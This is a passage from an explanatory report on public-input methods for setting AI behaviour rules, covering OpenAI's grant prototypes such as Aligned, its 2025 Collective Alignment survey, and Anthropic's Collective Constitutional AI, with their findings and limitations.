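Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with little or no access to online services. The tools also sometimes worked badly for participants in poorer countries. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing its discussions because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Aligned avoided this problem because it worked with written guidelines, but its participants still needed internet access, and the AI that refined their proposals had to interpret their writing correctly.

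OpenAI also reported that compromise is hard when a small group has strong opinions. Every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions. Majority voting produced results that those people strongly disliked. Aligned's scoring could not detect such a group by how strongly its members felt, because it recorded both mild and strong objections as 0.

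The Inclusive.AI team tested a possible remedy by giving participants voting tokens to distribute among statements. In one version, quadratic voting, the number of votes was the square root of the tokens used, so four tokens gave two votes. Participants could put more weight on what mattered most to them, but each extra vote for a statement took more tokens than the last. The team found that people considered a process fairer and more democratic when it showed how strongly participants felt and gave everyone an equal say.

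Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. Aligned used AI to reword proposals, which people then rated. Collective Dialogues found that the public trusted a process that combined AI with steps such as expert editing or a final vote on the policy. Aligned's ratings partly served the same purpose, but its scoring program assembled the finished constitution without a final vote.

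### The Collective Alignment team and the 2025 survey

OpenAI announced in the January summary that its new Collective Alignment team would run pilots to bring the grant prototypes into its work on steering models. In a talk that OpenAI posted in April 2024, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the team, said the team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into how the company develops and releases models (OpenAI, *Collective Alignment*, 2024, transcript).

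Lee described five projects as examples from the grant programme: Case Law, Collective Dialogues, Deliberation at Scale, Democratic Fine-Tuning and Ubuntu-AI. Aligned was not among them, and Lee used Collective Dialogues as the example when explaining bridging algorithms. Lee was not listing the prototypes that OpenAI had adopted, so the omission does not rule out that Aligned was one of them. IQ.wiki's *Ethan Shaotran* lists Lee among the collaborators on Aligned. If that is right, OpenAI's team knew the project well, but this does not show that the team used its code.

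OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the team's next major public exercise, which worked quite differently. OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge chatbot responses. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added some of their own.

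OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, so that it could compare people's preferences with the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This 80% is not comparable with Aligned's 93%, because it measures how often people's choices matched an AI's reading of existing rules, while Aligned's participants rated the rules themselves.

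OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated one, an AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the AI's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. But a researcher can read only so many responses, so the researcher-led method would be hard to use with many more participants.

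Internal reviewers made the final decisions. They considered risks that would not show up in individual preferences, such as whether a more permissive rule could help someone manipulate people on a mass scale. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said that changes to the most authoritative parts of the Spec were less likely to succeed. If OpenAI had considered adopting Aligned's constitution, the guidelines would presumably have faced a similar review, regardless of their level of support.

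OpenAI lists several limitations. It chose the prompts itself, its sample was small compared with the world's population, and participants did not weigh one principle against another. It also did not show them the final proposals, so it could have misread what they wanted. In Aligned, by contrast, participants approved the wording of each rule, but their ratings could not show whether they would like a model's responses when it followed the rule. A combined process could ask people to rate a proposed rule and then judge conversations in which a model applies it.

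OpenAI does not mention Aligned or Energize AI in its account of the 2025 exercise, and the method it describes does not use Aligned's guidelines or scoring formula. The two are connected through OpenAI's programme, which funded Aligned and from which the Collective Alignment team grew.

### A model trained on a public constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took public input further in 2023. It already used Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system gives feedback during training by checking responses against a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues (2024) describe replacing the company's list with one from the public. They collected and combined people's preferences through Polis, an online platform where participants submit statements and vote on them, and then trained a model to follow the resulting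 list.

About 1,000 American adults took part, only somewhat more than in Aligned's exercise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts that the public constitution had 75 principles and overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and tended to encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's more often prohibited bad behaviour. The model trained on it was less biased than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did equally well on several performance tests.

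Approval ratings cannot show whether a list of popular principles is too vague to change a model, or whether it would make the model less useful. The only way to find out is to build the model and test it, as was done for this comparison. The result covers one public constitution and one group of Americans, so it does not establish that public rules generally reduce bias. Anthropic said the project might be one of the first in which the public had collectively directed a model's behaviour through online deliberation.

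Energize AI's published program stops once it has a list of guidelines, and Shaotran and colleagues mention no trained model in their abstract. The team could have put Aligned's 30 guidelines into a model's instructions or training, then compared its responses with a second model's to see whether the guidelines had the effect their supporters expected. OpenAI had planned the grant programme with this kind of test in mind.

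A successful test does not lead a company to hand over the decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research connecting the two fields, concludes that major AI companies have clearly explored efforts to make alignment more democratic, but that these efforts do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". OpenAI's 2025 changes to its Model Spec are a partial exception because the public influenced the text, although the company chose the questions and which answers to accept.

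### After the pilot

According to IQ.wiki, Energize AI's founder, Shaotran, demonstrated another of the company's products, Spark, on 17 March 2024, two months after announcing Aligned's results. Spark is an assistant that handles email and schedules meetings. Shaotran's team came second in a hackathon at Elon Musk's company xAI that October, and in 2025 Shaotran left Harvard to join Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. IQ.wiki is a weak source, and its article does not describe any later test of Aligned or the project's closure. As of January 2025, OpenAI had last updated the repository containing the ten teams' code on 5 March 2024.
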